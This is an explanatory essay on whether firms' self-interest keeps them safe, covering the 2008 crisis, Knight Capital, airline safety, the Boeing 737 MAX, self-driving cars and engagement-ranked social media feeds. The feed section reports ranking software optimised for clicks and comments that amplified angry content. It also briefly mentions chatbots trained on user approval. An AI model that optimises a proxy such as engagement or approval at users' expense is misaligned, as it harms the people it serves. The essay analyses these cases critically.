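In the decade before the financial crisis of 2008, American regulators made the incentive argument part of their policy. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up after the crash, officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, argued that firms with strong incentives to protect their shareholders would regulate themselves. KUNC's *Human action and inaction caused 2008 financial crisis, report concludes* (2011) quotes the commission's description of the wider belief that "instincts for self-preservation" would keep large firms from taking fatal risks. The most influential defender of this belief was Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006.

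### Greenspan's argument and the decisions it supported

Greenspan (1997), in *The Evolution of Banking in a Market Economy*, argued that no market is ever truly unregulated, because "the self-interest of participants generates private market regulation". Firms that trade with each other check each other's finances and demand collateral. As historical evidence, he cited early American banks, which printed their own notes. People accepted an untested bank's notes only at a discount, which shrank as the bank showed that it could redeem them, so a bank that printed too many put a valuable reputation at risk. Greenspan also warned that people take less care when they think the government is protecting them, citing savings banks that had made disastrous investments with government-insured deposits.

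Earlier that year, Greenspan's *Government regulation and derivative contracts* (1997) had applied the principle to derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Banks negotiated many of these privately, or "over the counter". He said that customers insisted on dealers with strong credit ratings, and that dealers feared a damaged reputation far more than a lawsuit. He saw no need for the government to regulate such contracts between institutions, but allowed that regulation might help where private incentives were weak or where people could not pursue their interests effectively.

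In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), under Brooksley Born, asked whether these contracts needed new rules. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) objected the same day. In July, Greenspan (1998), in *The regulation of OTC derivatives*, told Congress that the Federal Reserve supported a "standstill" on new CFTC rules. That September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions, came so close to collapse that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought its creditors together to rescue it. Members of Congress then asked a group of senior regulators to study the market. The regulators unanimously recommended leaving most of these contracts outside the CFTC's rules. A U.S. Senate committee heard their findings in 2000, and Congress passed a law to that effect in December.

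Regulators trusted the banks in other ways too. In 2004 the SEC set up a voluntary programme for supervising the largest investment banks. The Federal Reserve had the power to restrict irresponsible mortgage lending but made little use of it, even after one of its governors, Edward Gramlich, raised the problem with Greenspan in 2000.

Born, who later sat on the FCIC, blames the crisis on decades of deregulation (Born 2013). Others put more of the blame on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that could borrow cheaply because investors assumed the government would back them. That explanation fits Greenspan's warning about government protection, but the FCIC's majority concluded that the two companies contributed to the crisis but were not a primary cause.

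### The testimony of October 2008

Greenspan testified to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform on 23 October 2008, five weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The transcript, published as *The Financial Crisis and the Role of Federal Regulators* (2010), records him saying that people who had relied on lenders' self-interest to protect shareholders, "myself especially", were in "a state of shocked disbelief". Asked where he had gone wrong, he said he had "made a mistake in presuming that the self-interest of organizations" made them the best protectors of their own shareholders. He said he had found "a flaw in the model" he used to understand the world, after 40 years of what he considered good evidence that it worked.

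He still thought that derivatives based on interest rates and currencies worked well. He admitted that he did not fully understand why the banks had failed to protect themselves, but he offered two explanations. The first was that firms that packaged mortgages believed they could sell them so fast that their own capital was never at risk, so they had no incentive to check the loans. This is a failure of the cost condition. The second was that the models that priced the risk relied on data from only the previous two decades, which he called "a period of euphoria". If that is right, the knowledge condition failed as well.

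Christopher Cox, who chaired the SEC, told the same hearing that voluntary regulation of financial conglomerates "does not work".

### How mortgage securities passed on risk and hid it

A bank that keeps a mortgage loses money if the borrower stops paying. By 2005 much of the industry worked differently:

1. A lender made a loan and quickly sold it. Many lenders stopped checking whether borrowers could repay, including "subprime" borrowers, who had poor credit records.
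2. An investment bank pooled thousands of loans and sold the right to the repayments in slices. The bottom slice took the first losses, and the top slice lost money only after losses had used up everything below it.
3. A rating agency, which the investment bank paid, gave most of the pool its safest grade, AAA.
4. The lower slices were harder to sell, so banks pooled them again into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). The agencies rated most of these AAA too.
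5. Some investors bought protection through credit default swaps. The buyer of a swap pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the security defaults. Sellers such as the insurance group AIG did not have to hold the reserves that ordinary insurance requires.

Buyers of swaps did not need to own the security, so any number of them could bet on the same mortgages. By October 2008 the swaps market had a face value of $58 trillion. Cox said firms could not tell where the exposures were, which made risk very hard to price anywhere in the system.

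The AAA ratings depended on how likely borrowers were to default together. Take ten loans, each with a 10 per cent chance of default, and a slice that loses money only if at least four of them default. If the defaults are independent, the chances of zero, one, two and three defaults are 0.349, 0.387, 0.194 and 0.057, so the chance of four or more is

1 − (0.349 + 0.387 + 0.194 + 0.057) = 0.013, or 1.3 per cent

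Now suppose that defaults depend on house prices. There is a 90 per cent chance that prices hold up, and each borrower then has a 5 per cent chance of default. There is a 10 per cent chance that prices fall, and each borrower then has a 55 per cent chance of default. A single loan is as risky as before, because 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%. But if prices fall, the slice has a 90 per cent chance of losing money.

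A bank then combines ten such slices, each from a different town, into a CDO whose top slice loses money only if at least four of the ten do.

| | Defaults independent | Defaults depend on national house prices |
|---|---|---|
| One loan defaults | 10% | 10% |
| First slice loses money | 1.3% | 9.1% |
| Top slice of the CDO loses money | about 1 in 190,000 | about 1 in 10 |

The second round of pooling makes the top slice almost completely safe if defaults in different towns are independent, but adds no safety if house prices fall everywhere at once. Rating agencies allowed for some connection between defaults in their actual models, but far too little. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the FCIC.

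Banks also kept many of these securities and had borrowed heavily. Worth's *Lessons from the Fall* quotes the commission as saying that if a firm had $40 of debt for each dollar of capital, a fall of less than 3 per cent in the value of its assets could wipe it out. Shareholders can lose only what they own, which is the cap at *W* in the formula for when release pays. Creditors bear the remaining losses, or taxpayers do if the government steps in, as it did for AIG with commitments of more than $180 billion. About four million families had lost their homes by the time the commission reported in 2011.

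### Charles Prince and the music

In July 2007 Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, told the *Financial Times* that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance", and that Citigroup was still dancing. He was talking about loans for company takeovers, not mortgages, and he expected trouble when the music stopped. He later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that no bank could credibly have pulled out of that business alone.

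Henry Paulson, then Treasury Secretary, recalls in his memoir that Prince asked at a dinner that summer whether regulators could order the banks not to take all these risks. Like the western steamboat owners who wanted licensed engineers, Prince was asking for a rule that would also bind his competitors. He could see the danger but carried on because the other banks would, so the condition about all actors had failed.

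Prince may have overstated the pressure. Goldman Sachs began cutting its exposure to mortgages in December 2006 and came through the crisis better than most of its rivals. But it cut that exposure partly by selling the risk to other investors, so its caution protected its own shareholders more than the financial system.

### Bonuses and mistakes

Banks paid bonuses every year out of that year's profits, while a bad mortgage could take several years to default. A trader might make the bank $20 million a year for four years by selling protection against defaults, then lose $200 million in the fifth. With a bonus of 10 per cent of each year's profits, the trader would keep $8 million and the bank would end up $128 million worse off.

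Stanley O'Neal, the head of Merrill Lynch, received a package worth more than $91 million for 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Merrill lost nearly $8 billion the next year, and O'Neal left with a further $161 million. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) examines the pay of the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman, two investment banks that collapsed. Between 2000 and 2008, the Bear Stearns executives took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales, and the Lehman executives about $1 billion. The banks did not recover the bonuses, and both groups came out ahead over the period even after their remaining shares crashed.

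InvestmentNews' *Crisis panel verdict* reports that the commission found stock options encouraged firms to borrow more. An option pays its holder if the share price rises and costs nothing if it falls, so the holder benefits from bigger swings in the price. Senior executives saw the danger in these pay schemes but believed they could not change them. Sanford Weill, Prince's predecessor at Citigroup, told the commission that firms had copied one another.

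Other economists think that bankers mostly made an honest mistake. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz, in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), compared nearly 100 American banks. Banks whose chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders did no better in the crisis, and perhaps somewhat worse. The chief executives had not sold their shares beforehand and lost more than $30 million each on average. James Cayne of Bear Stearns sold his stake, once worth about $1 billion, for $61 million.

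To learn what people lower down believed, Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong looked up the homes that 400 managers in the mortgage securities business bought and sold for themselves (*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, 2014). If these managers had expected a crash, they should have sold their houses or put off buying. On average they did neither, and some groups bought more housing at the height of the boom. Prince also seems to have been unaware of the danger in Citigroup's own mortgage securities. He told the FCIC that it would not have helped him to hear of a "one in a billion chance" that $40 billion of them would go bad.

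This is good evidence that most bankers did not see the crash coming, and error looks like the better explanation for the chief executives' behavior. Bonuses may still have played a part. People who earn a fortune from a product have little reason to look for its faults, and neither study covers mortgage brokers, who earned a fee on each loan and never owned it. But the incentive argument predicts that people with large stakes will be careful, and many of these chief executives had most of their wealth in their banks. Their shares also aligned their interests only with those of other shareholders, who can profit from risks that a heavily indebted bank imposes on everyone else.

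### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a trading firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, could not pass its losses on to anyone. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, about 45 minutes of trading with faulty software cost the firm more than $460 million.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was designed to stop when a counter showed that it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the switch that had once turned it on. A technician copied the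 new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened on 1 August, the switch turned on Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending orders long after it had filled the originals. The 212 customer orders it processed led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which set off Power Peg there too.

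Knight had missed several warnings. From about 8.01 that morning, its system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but employees did not usually read such messages. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the trading when the account passed it.

The loss came to about $10 million a minute. The software also moved share prices, which hurt some other traders and helped others, but Knight bore the main cost immediately. Within days it needed $400 million from outside investors, and it merged with another firm the following year. The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident. Knight had a strong financial reason to make that check, but nobody there realised how much depended on it.

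The accident also counts against the idea that firms learn enough from small failures to avoid large ones. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

Since July 2011, an SEC rule had also required firms like Knight to have controls against erroneous orders. Knight's staff reviewed its controls and concluded that they met the rule, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) brought its first case under the rule against Knight, which agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3 per cent of what it had already lost in the accident.

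## Airliners and self-driving cars, 1926 to 2026: where safety has paid

The airlines' safety record is the best evidence for the incentive argument. Airlines bear the losses from a crash quickly and publicly, and they have made flying about 40 times safer in half a century. Knight Capital also lost money within days of its accident, but the prospect of such a loss had not made it careful enough.

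Arnold Barnett, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his co-author Jan Reig Torra measure the risk as deaths per passenger boarding. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives their worldwide figures:

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
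| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

An airline passenger's risk of dying in a crash has halved roughly every ten years. At the latest rate, someone who boarded one flight a day could expect to fly for about 37,500 years before being killed.

The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 394 deaths on board in 2025, about twice the five-year average, but a single Air India crash accounted for 241 of them. Fatal accidents have still become rarer over the longer term, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

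Pinker's wider claim, that accident deaths in general fell by more than 95 per cent, rests on his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which gives American figures for the twentieth century. The risk of death fell by 99 per cent for plane crashes, 96 per cent for car accidents and 95 per cent for accidents at work, but by 92 per cent for fires, 90 per cent for drowning and 59 per cent for falls, so his summary slightly overstates the improvement in accidents at home. The figure for cars is per mile driven. Per head of population, American road deaths have fallen by only about 60 per cent since 1937, because people drive much more. These are still large improvements, and companies achieved many of them in products they sold for profit.

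The airline figures leave out deaths from the spread of Covid-19 on planes, which Barnett and Reig Torra estimate separately at about 4,760 worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022. In the United States, most of the dead would have been people who caught the virus from a passenger after the flight. Those deaths were an externality, and no airline lost customers over them.

### Why airlines learn from crashes

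A plane crash is hard to hide because it leaves wreckage, flight recorders and a list of the dead. Investigators can usually work out the cause within a year or two, whereas nobody could trace the harm from leaded petrol or PFOA that quickly.

Most crashes also involve several things going wrong at once. The psychologist James Reason compared an airline's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only when the holes line up. Investigators who find a hole can tell every airline about it, so one company's crash makes the others safer, but only if somebody publishes the findings. IATA found that countries completed only 63 per cent of the reports they owed on accidents between 2019 and 2023. In Africa, which has the highest accident rate of any region, they completed 19 per cent.

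In the 1920s, anyone in America could fly passengers in any plane. *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a history by the Federal Aviation Administration, recounts that aviation businesses pushed the government to set safety standards, and that industry leaders believed aviation could not reach its full commercial potential without them. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 had the government license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. Certification matters for the incentive argument because a manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator that a design is safe before airlines can carry passengers in it.

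Barnett credits the long improvement to better technology, such as collision-warning systems, to extensive training, and to the work of bodies like the FAA. Differences between countries suggest that the last two matter a lot. From 2018 to 2022, passengers in the least safe group of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest group. Airlines everywhere buy similar planes and have similar reasons to avoid crashes, so most of the gap must come from something else. Poverty probably explains some of it, since training, airports and inspectors all cost money.

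### What a crash costs an airline

How much of this safety would airlines provide out of self-interest alone? Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, writes an airline's expected safety cost per flight as

*e*(*S*) + (1 − *S*) × *D*

where *S* is the chance that the flight does not crash, *e*(*S*) the cost of prevention and *D* the cost of a crash to the airline. Prevention gets steadily more expensive as *S* approaches 1. The total is lowest where *e*′(*S*) = *D*, which is the point at which a little more prevention would cost as much as it saved.

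An airline that minimises this sum ignores any harm not included in *D*. Suppose, for illustration, that halving the risk doubles the cost of prevention, so that *e*(*S*) = *k*/(1 − *S*) for some constant *k*. The cheapest level of risk is then √(*k*/*D*), so an airline that bears only a quarter of the harm from a crash will run twice the risk it would if it bore all the harm.

Airlines might buy more safety than this if passengers would pay extra for it. But passengers can't see how well an airline trains its pilots, and crashes are too rare for them to judge by. Savage thinks this is why mainstream airlines seldom compete on safety. Airlines are also tempted to cheat, because skimping on maintenance saves money now and may not cause a crash for years. The temptation is greatest for an airline close to bankruptcy, which may no longer exist when it would have to pay for a crash.

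Several studies have measured how customers and investors react to crashes. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) note that airlines insure themselves against most direct costs of an accident but cannot insure against losing customers. They found that crashes reduced demand little or not at all before the US government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, and found only weak signs of a drop after that. Savage puts their estimate of the loss at 10 to 15 per cent of one month's traffic. A study in Taiwan found a larger effect, with monthly traffic down about 22 per cent for two and a half months. Rival airlines also temporarily lost about 5 per cent of their passengers, which gives careful airlines a reason to want rules for careless ones.

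Airline shareholders lost little from accidents. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, report that an airline's shares lost an average of $4.5 million in value after an accident. For a crash that killed 100 people, that would be $45,000 per death. Borenstein and Zimmerman call the loss quite small compared with the total cost to society.

Penalties this small can't explain why flying is so safe. But the studies may underestimate how strongly the market can punish crashes. Passengers who trust the regulator may blame a crash on bad luck, and might react far more strongly if nobody inspected the planes. Savage also notes that passengers do avoid airlines with a notoriously bad record, some of which have had to shrink or close. Nobody can check how an unregulated industry would have behaved, because government policy shaped scheduled passenger services in almost every market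 (Borenstein and Rose, 2014, *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*).

The industry's own audits offer some evidence for self-regulation. In 2025 airlines on IATA's audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. But careful airlines may be more likely to join the register, just as careful factory owners were more likely to have their boilers inspected when inspection was voluntary in Britain.

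The airline record therefore supports the conditional version of the incentive argument better than the strong one. Airlines wanted to be safe and had good commercial reasons to be, but they reached their present level of safety under certification, inspection and compulsory accident investigation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had more to lose from a crash than any airline. The 737 MAX was its best-selling jet ever, and a design fault could ground the whole fleet. Two of the jets crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

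The fullest account is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote it, drawing on 18 months of interviews and about 600,000 pages of records. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the plane's certification followed the rules.

Boeing was under great financial pressure to compete with the A320neo, a new fuel-efficient jet from its European rival Airbus. It chose to update the 737, a design from the 1960s, and gave it larger engines in a different position. In some conditions these engines made the plane less stable and tended to pitch its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

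MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. This went against long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020). If the sensor wrongly showed that the plane's nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could pull it back up, but MCAS would then read the same faulty sensor and push it down again.

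People at Boeing came across parts of the problem years before the crashes:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA, and no rule required it to.
- In 2013 staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Calling it a new function, they wrote, might have "a greater certification and training impact".
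- In 2015 a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the design.
- In March 2016 two senior managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the new version.
- In 2017 and 2018 Boeing delivered planes knowing that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of them.

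On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the power to the tail control, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew fought MCAS more than 20 times on the same plane before it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

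The moderate version of the argument relies on correction, which came too slowly in this case. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for the same reason, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the plane before the FAA did.

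Levin (2020) reported in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* that the crashes cost Boeing "billions of dollars". In January 2020, Boeing itself estimated the cost at $18.6 billion. A year later it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, most of it as compensation for airlines.

Boeing's gain from playing down MCAS was much smaller. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator, and Southwest's first order was for 150 planes. If disclosure would have led to simulator training and prevented the crashes, Boeing was risking $18.6 billion to save $150 million on that order. The risk was worth taking only if the chance of disaster was below about 0.8 per cent. Boeing also had other customers and a schedule to keep, so its real gain was larger, but it's hard to believe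 anyone at the company would have knowingly made this bet.

The timing condition held, since the first crash came 17 months after the plane entered service, and much of the cost fell on Boeing. The knowledge condition failed in an unusual way, because Boeing had the relevant facts but they were split among different people. The committee's staff concluded that the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

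The condition on decision-makers failed more clearly. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule. After the first flight in 2016, before the MAX had carried any passengers, Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options for keeping to that schedule. Boeing also paid the employees who acted for the FAA, and 39 per cent of those who answered a company survey in 2016 perceived "undue pressure". The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job in December 2019 but left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits.

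Competition with Airbus made all this worse. In July 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the 737 factory, told its general manager that the military would halt production over safety problems like the ones he was seeing. By Pierson's account, the manager replied that the military was "not a profit-making organization". Pierson's warnings were about work in the factory rather than MCAS, but the reply shows how a manager can see profit as a reason to continue production.

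### Waymo, Cruise, Uber and Tesla

Self-driving cars are a newer test, and the product is itself an AI system. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the safest company has done best commercially, partly because of its safety.

Uber's self-driving unit had the worst reputation. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. Uber stopped testing for months, and in December 2020 it handed the unit to the start-up Aurora, along with a $400 million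 investment.

Cruise, which belonged mainly to General Motors, expanded quickly in San Francisco. In October 2023 a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's permits three weeks later, and state regulators said that Cruise had not at first told them about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

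Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, expanded more slowly and published far more about its safety. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury, and 92 per cent fewer that injured a pedestrian. By early 2026 the company reported a similar result over 127 million miles. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but companies must report such crashes to the US government, so outsiders can check the counts.

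Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to show that it prevents deaths. American drivers have about 1.26 fatal injuries per 100 million miles, so 127 million miles of ordinary driving would be expected to result in only 1.6 deaths. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Investors still valued the company at $126 billion in February 2026, when it was providing about 400,000 rides a week.

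Safety clearly affected what happened to Cruise, because a company without a permit can't sell rides, but it is less clear that safety decided the whole contest. When General Motors gave up on Cruise, it blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, and both problems would have existed without the crash. Uber sold its self-driving unit more than two years after Herzberg's death, during a pandemic that had badly hurt its main business. Waymo had a head start and a very rich parent company, Alphabet, which could afford to wait for revenue. Waymo's caution may have been a result of that money as much as a cause of its success, and four companies are too few to separate the two effects.

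The penalty that hurt Cruise most also came from a regulator. California could impose it quickly because the victim was visible, the car had recorded the crash, and the company needed permission to operate.

Tesla fits poorly with the idea that safety brings success. It sold driver-assistance software to ordinary car owners for years, and critics accused it of using them as test drivers. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered it to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash that killed a young woman while the software was on. Tesla had started a robotaxi service in Austin that June, with an employee in each car to watch for trouble, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides without one. The service was still much smaller than Waymo's. Yet Tesla's market value at the end of 2025 was more than ten times the value investors put on Waymo two months later. Much of Tesla's value came from its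 ordinary cars and from hopes for its robots, but the accusations about safety had not stopped investors from buying its stock.

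## Social media feeds and companion chatbots, 2009 to 2026: measures that rewarded harm

The harm from a social media feed is much harder to see than a plane crash, because while some users become more anxious or more hostile to strangers, they might have done so anyway. No social media company set out to cause this. The companies trained software to increase easily measured quantities, such as clicks and comments, and upsetting content sometimes increased them. Chatbot developers later had the same problem when they used their users' approval as a measure. These incentives were unintended, and the people who chose the measures often learned what they were rewarding only after release.

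### How a feed ranks posts

Facebook added its "like" button in 2009, and that year it also began to sort posts by popularity instead of time. A modern feed works roughly like this:

1. The software collects the posts a user could see, often more than a thousand.
2. For each post, it predicts how likely this user is to click, like, share or comment, and how long they will look.
3. It multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results.
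4. It shows the posts with the highest scores first, records what the user does, and uses the record to improve its predictions.

A post's score is calculated by multiplying the predicted chance of each action by that action's weight, then adding the results. In 2018 Facebook gave a like a weight of 1, a plain reshare 5 and a substantial comment 30, according to internal documents that Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described in the Wall Street Journal in 2021.

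In an invented example, post A explains a town's new bus routes, and post B accuses the council of using them to cheat residents.

| | Weight | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a reshare | 5 | 2% | 3% |
| Chance of a substantial comment | 30 | 1% | 4% |
| Score | | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| Readers who would call it worth their time | not counted | 70% | 30% |

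On likes alone, A would rank well ahead of B. B comes first because angry readers write long comments, and it would do so at any comment weight above about 3.3. The feed will favour the post that most readers regret even if the predictions are perfectly accurate. Facebook asks some users whether a post was worth their time, but it has far more data on clicks and comments than on regrets.

Smitha Milli and colleagues looked for this gap on Twitter in February 2023. They showed 806 users the tweets the ranking algorithm had picked for them and the newest tweets from accounts they followed. Among political tweets, 62 per cent of the algorithm's picks expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent of the newest tweets. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they did not prefer its political ones.

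The gap can also widen over time, because people who write posts learn what the ranking rewards and write more of it.

### "Meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly posts that friends and family would discuss. Research suggested that talking to people they knew was better for users' wellbeing than passively watching videos. Hagey and Horwitz report that the company also had a commercial worry, because users had been commenting and posting less through 2017 and staff feared they might eventually leave.

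The documents came from Frances Haugen, a former product manager who copied thousands of pages before leaving in 2021. They show that Facebook's researchers soon found a problem with the new weights. One internal memo reported that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". European political parties told the company that they had changed what they posted. One in Poland estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative.

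From 2017 Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing many angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the Washington Post that Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were as active as before.

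That last result is hard for both sides of the argument to explain. A critic who thinks Facebook spread anger because it was profitable has to explain why the company lost nothing by removing the reward. But the incentive argument predicts that a company will quickly stop a harm that earns it nothing, and this one continued for three years.

Other fixes did involve a tradeoff. In 2020 staff proposed that Facebook stop boosting posts that its software predicted would spread through long chains of resharing, as it had already done for political and health topics. According to an internal summary, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was unwilling to extend the change if it meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions", a proxy measure the company had adopted for the sake of wellbeing.

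US senators later asked Facebook how it settled conflicts between its main targets and its measures of harm. Bickert (2021), the company's head of content policy, replied in writing that its goals and incentives were meant to build "the best app over the long term". The dispute over resharing shows how hard that aim is to apply when every manager has the main targets on a dashboard but the measures of harm are in a researcher's memo.

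### Zuckerberg's version of the incentive argument

Haugen testified to the Senate on 5 October 2021 that Facebook put profit before safety. Zuckerberg replied that night in a post to his staff. He wrote that he could think of no technology company that sets out to make people angry or depressed, and that "the moral, business and product incentives all point in the opposite direction" (Zuckerberg, *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*). He argued that advertisers do not want their ads next to angry content, and that the 2018 change had reduced the time people spent on Facebook, as the company had expected. A few months earlier, Facebook (2021) had also argued that extremism was bad for its business.

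The second reason is somewhat convincing. Facebook did give up some viewing time, which a company that cared only about the current quarter's advertising revenue would not have done. The first reason is weaker. In July 2020 more than a thousand advertisers stopped buying ads on Facebook over its handling of hate speech, yet its revenue that quarter was 22 per cent higher than a year earlier. The pandemic had pushed business online, which hides some of the boycott's effect, but the boycott clearly did not cost Facebook enough to force a change.

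Zuckerberg's claim is also mostly about intention. Nobody at Facebook needed to want angry users for the weights to reward anger.

Later in the post he warned that if companies were attacked for studying their own effects, they would conclude that "it's safer not to look at all". He was complaining about Haugen, but the incentive he described is real. DuPont's executives had acted on it in 1991, when they put off studying PFOA until someone sued. Facebook deserves some credit for doing the research.

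### LeCun and Russell on the same facts

In the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Yann LeCun used Facebook, then his employer, as an example of how people correct flawed objectives. He wrote that people needed a way to change objectives quickly when problems surface. By his account, Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent as a criterion about two years earlier. It now limited clickbait and favoured posts that friends had shared.

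Stuart Russell replied that this "makes my point for me", because Facebook had changed the objective after it proved to be the wrong one. He wrote that the platform was extremely powerful because it connected with billions of people for hours a day, even though it was not especially intelligent. Capable people had still given it a bad objective, something LeCun had called stupid to do. Russell assumed that the replacement was also a fixed objective, inside a corporation built to maximise another one, profit.

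The replacement LeCun praised was the 2018 change. Facebook's researchers had already found that it favoured toxic posts, although the public learned this only in 2021. Russell was right that the new objective would itself need correcting. LeCun was right that the company could change its objective without much difficulty, since it eventually cut the weight of the angry-face reaction to zero. But his argument depends on how quickly people make such changes, and although any engineer could have edited that number in minutes, Facebook took years to do it.

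Russell added that taxation, the usual remedy for external costs, may not be available for harm of this kind. A government can measure a factory's emissions and tax them, but it is much harder to put a price on a change in what people believe or want.

### What experiments have found

If feeds harm people, removing or changing them should help. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two colleagues tested this in 2018 by paying Americans to leave Facebook. For the 2020 election, Meta (Facebook's parent company) worked with outside academics, who randomly changed what consenting users saw. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Allcott each led some of these studies. In 2024, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter, without the platform's help.

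| Experiment | What changed | Effect on wellbeing | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues, 2018, about 1,700 people | No Facebook for four weeks | Up 0.09 standard deviations | Overall index down 0.16 standard deviations, but no clear change in hostility to the other party |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020, about 35,000 people | No Facebook, or no Instagram, for six weeks | Up 0.06 (Facebook) and 0.04 (Instagram) | None detected |
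| Guess and colleagues, 2020, about 23,000 Facebook users | Newest posts first, for three months | Not the main question | None detected, though people spent much less time on the site |
| Nyhan and colleagues, 2020, about 23,000 people | A third less content from like-minded sources | Not the main question | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues, 2024, 1,256 people | More or less partisan hostility in the feed, for ten days | Not the main question | About 2 points on a 100-point scale of warmth towards the other party |

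A standard deviation measures how widely people differ. An improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, so the average gains from quitting are small.

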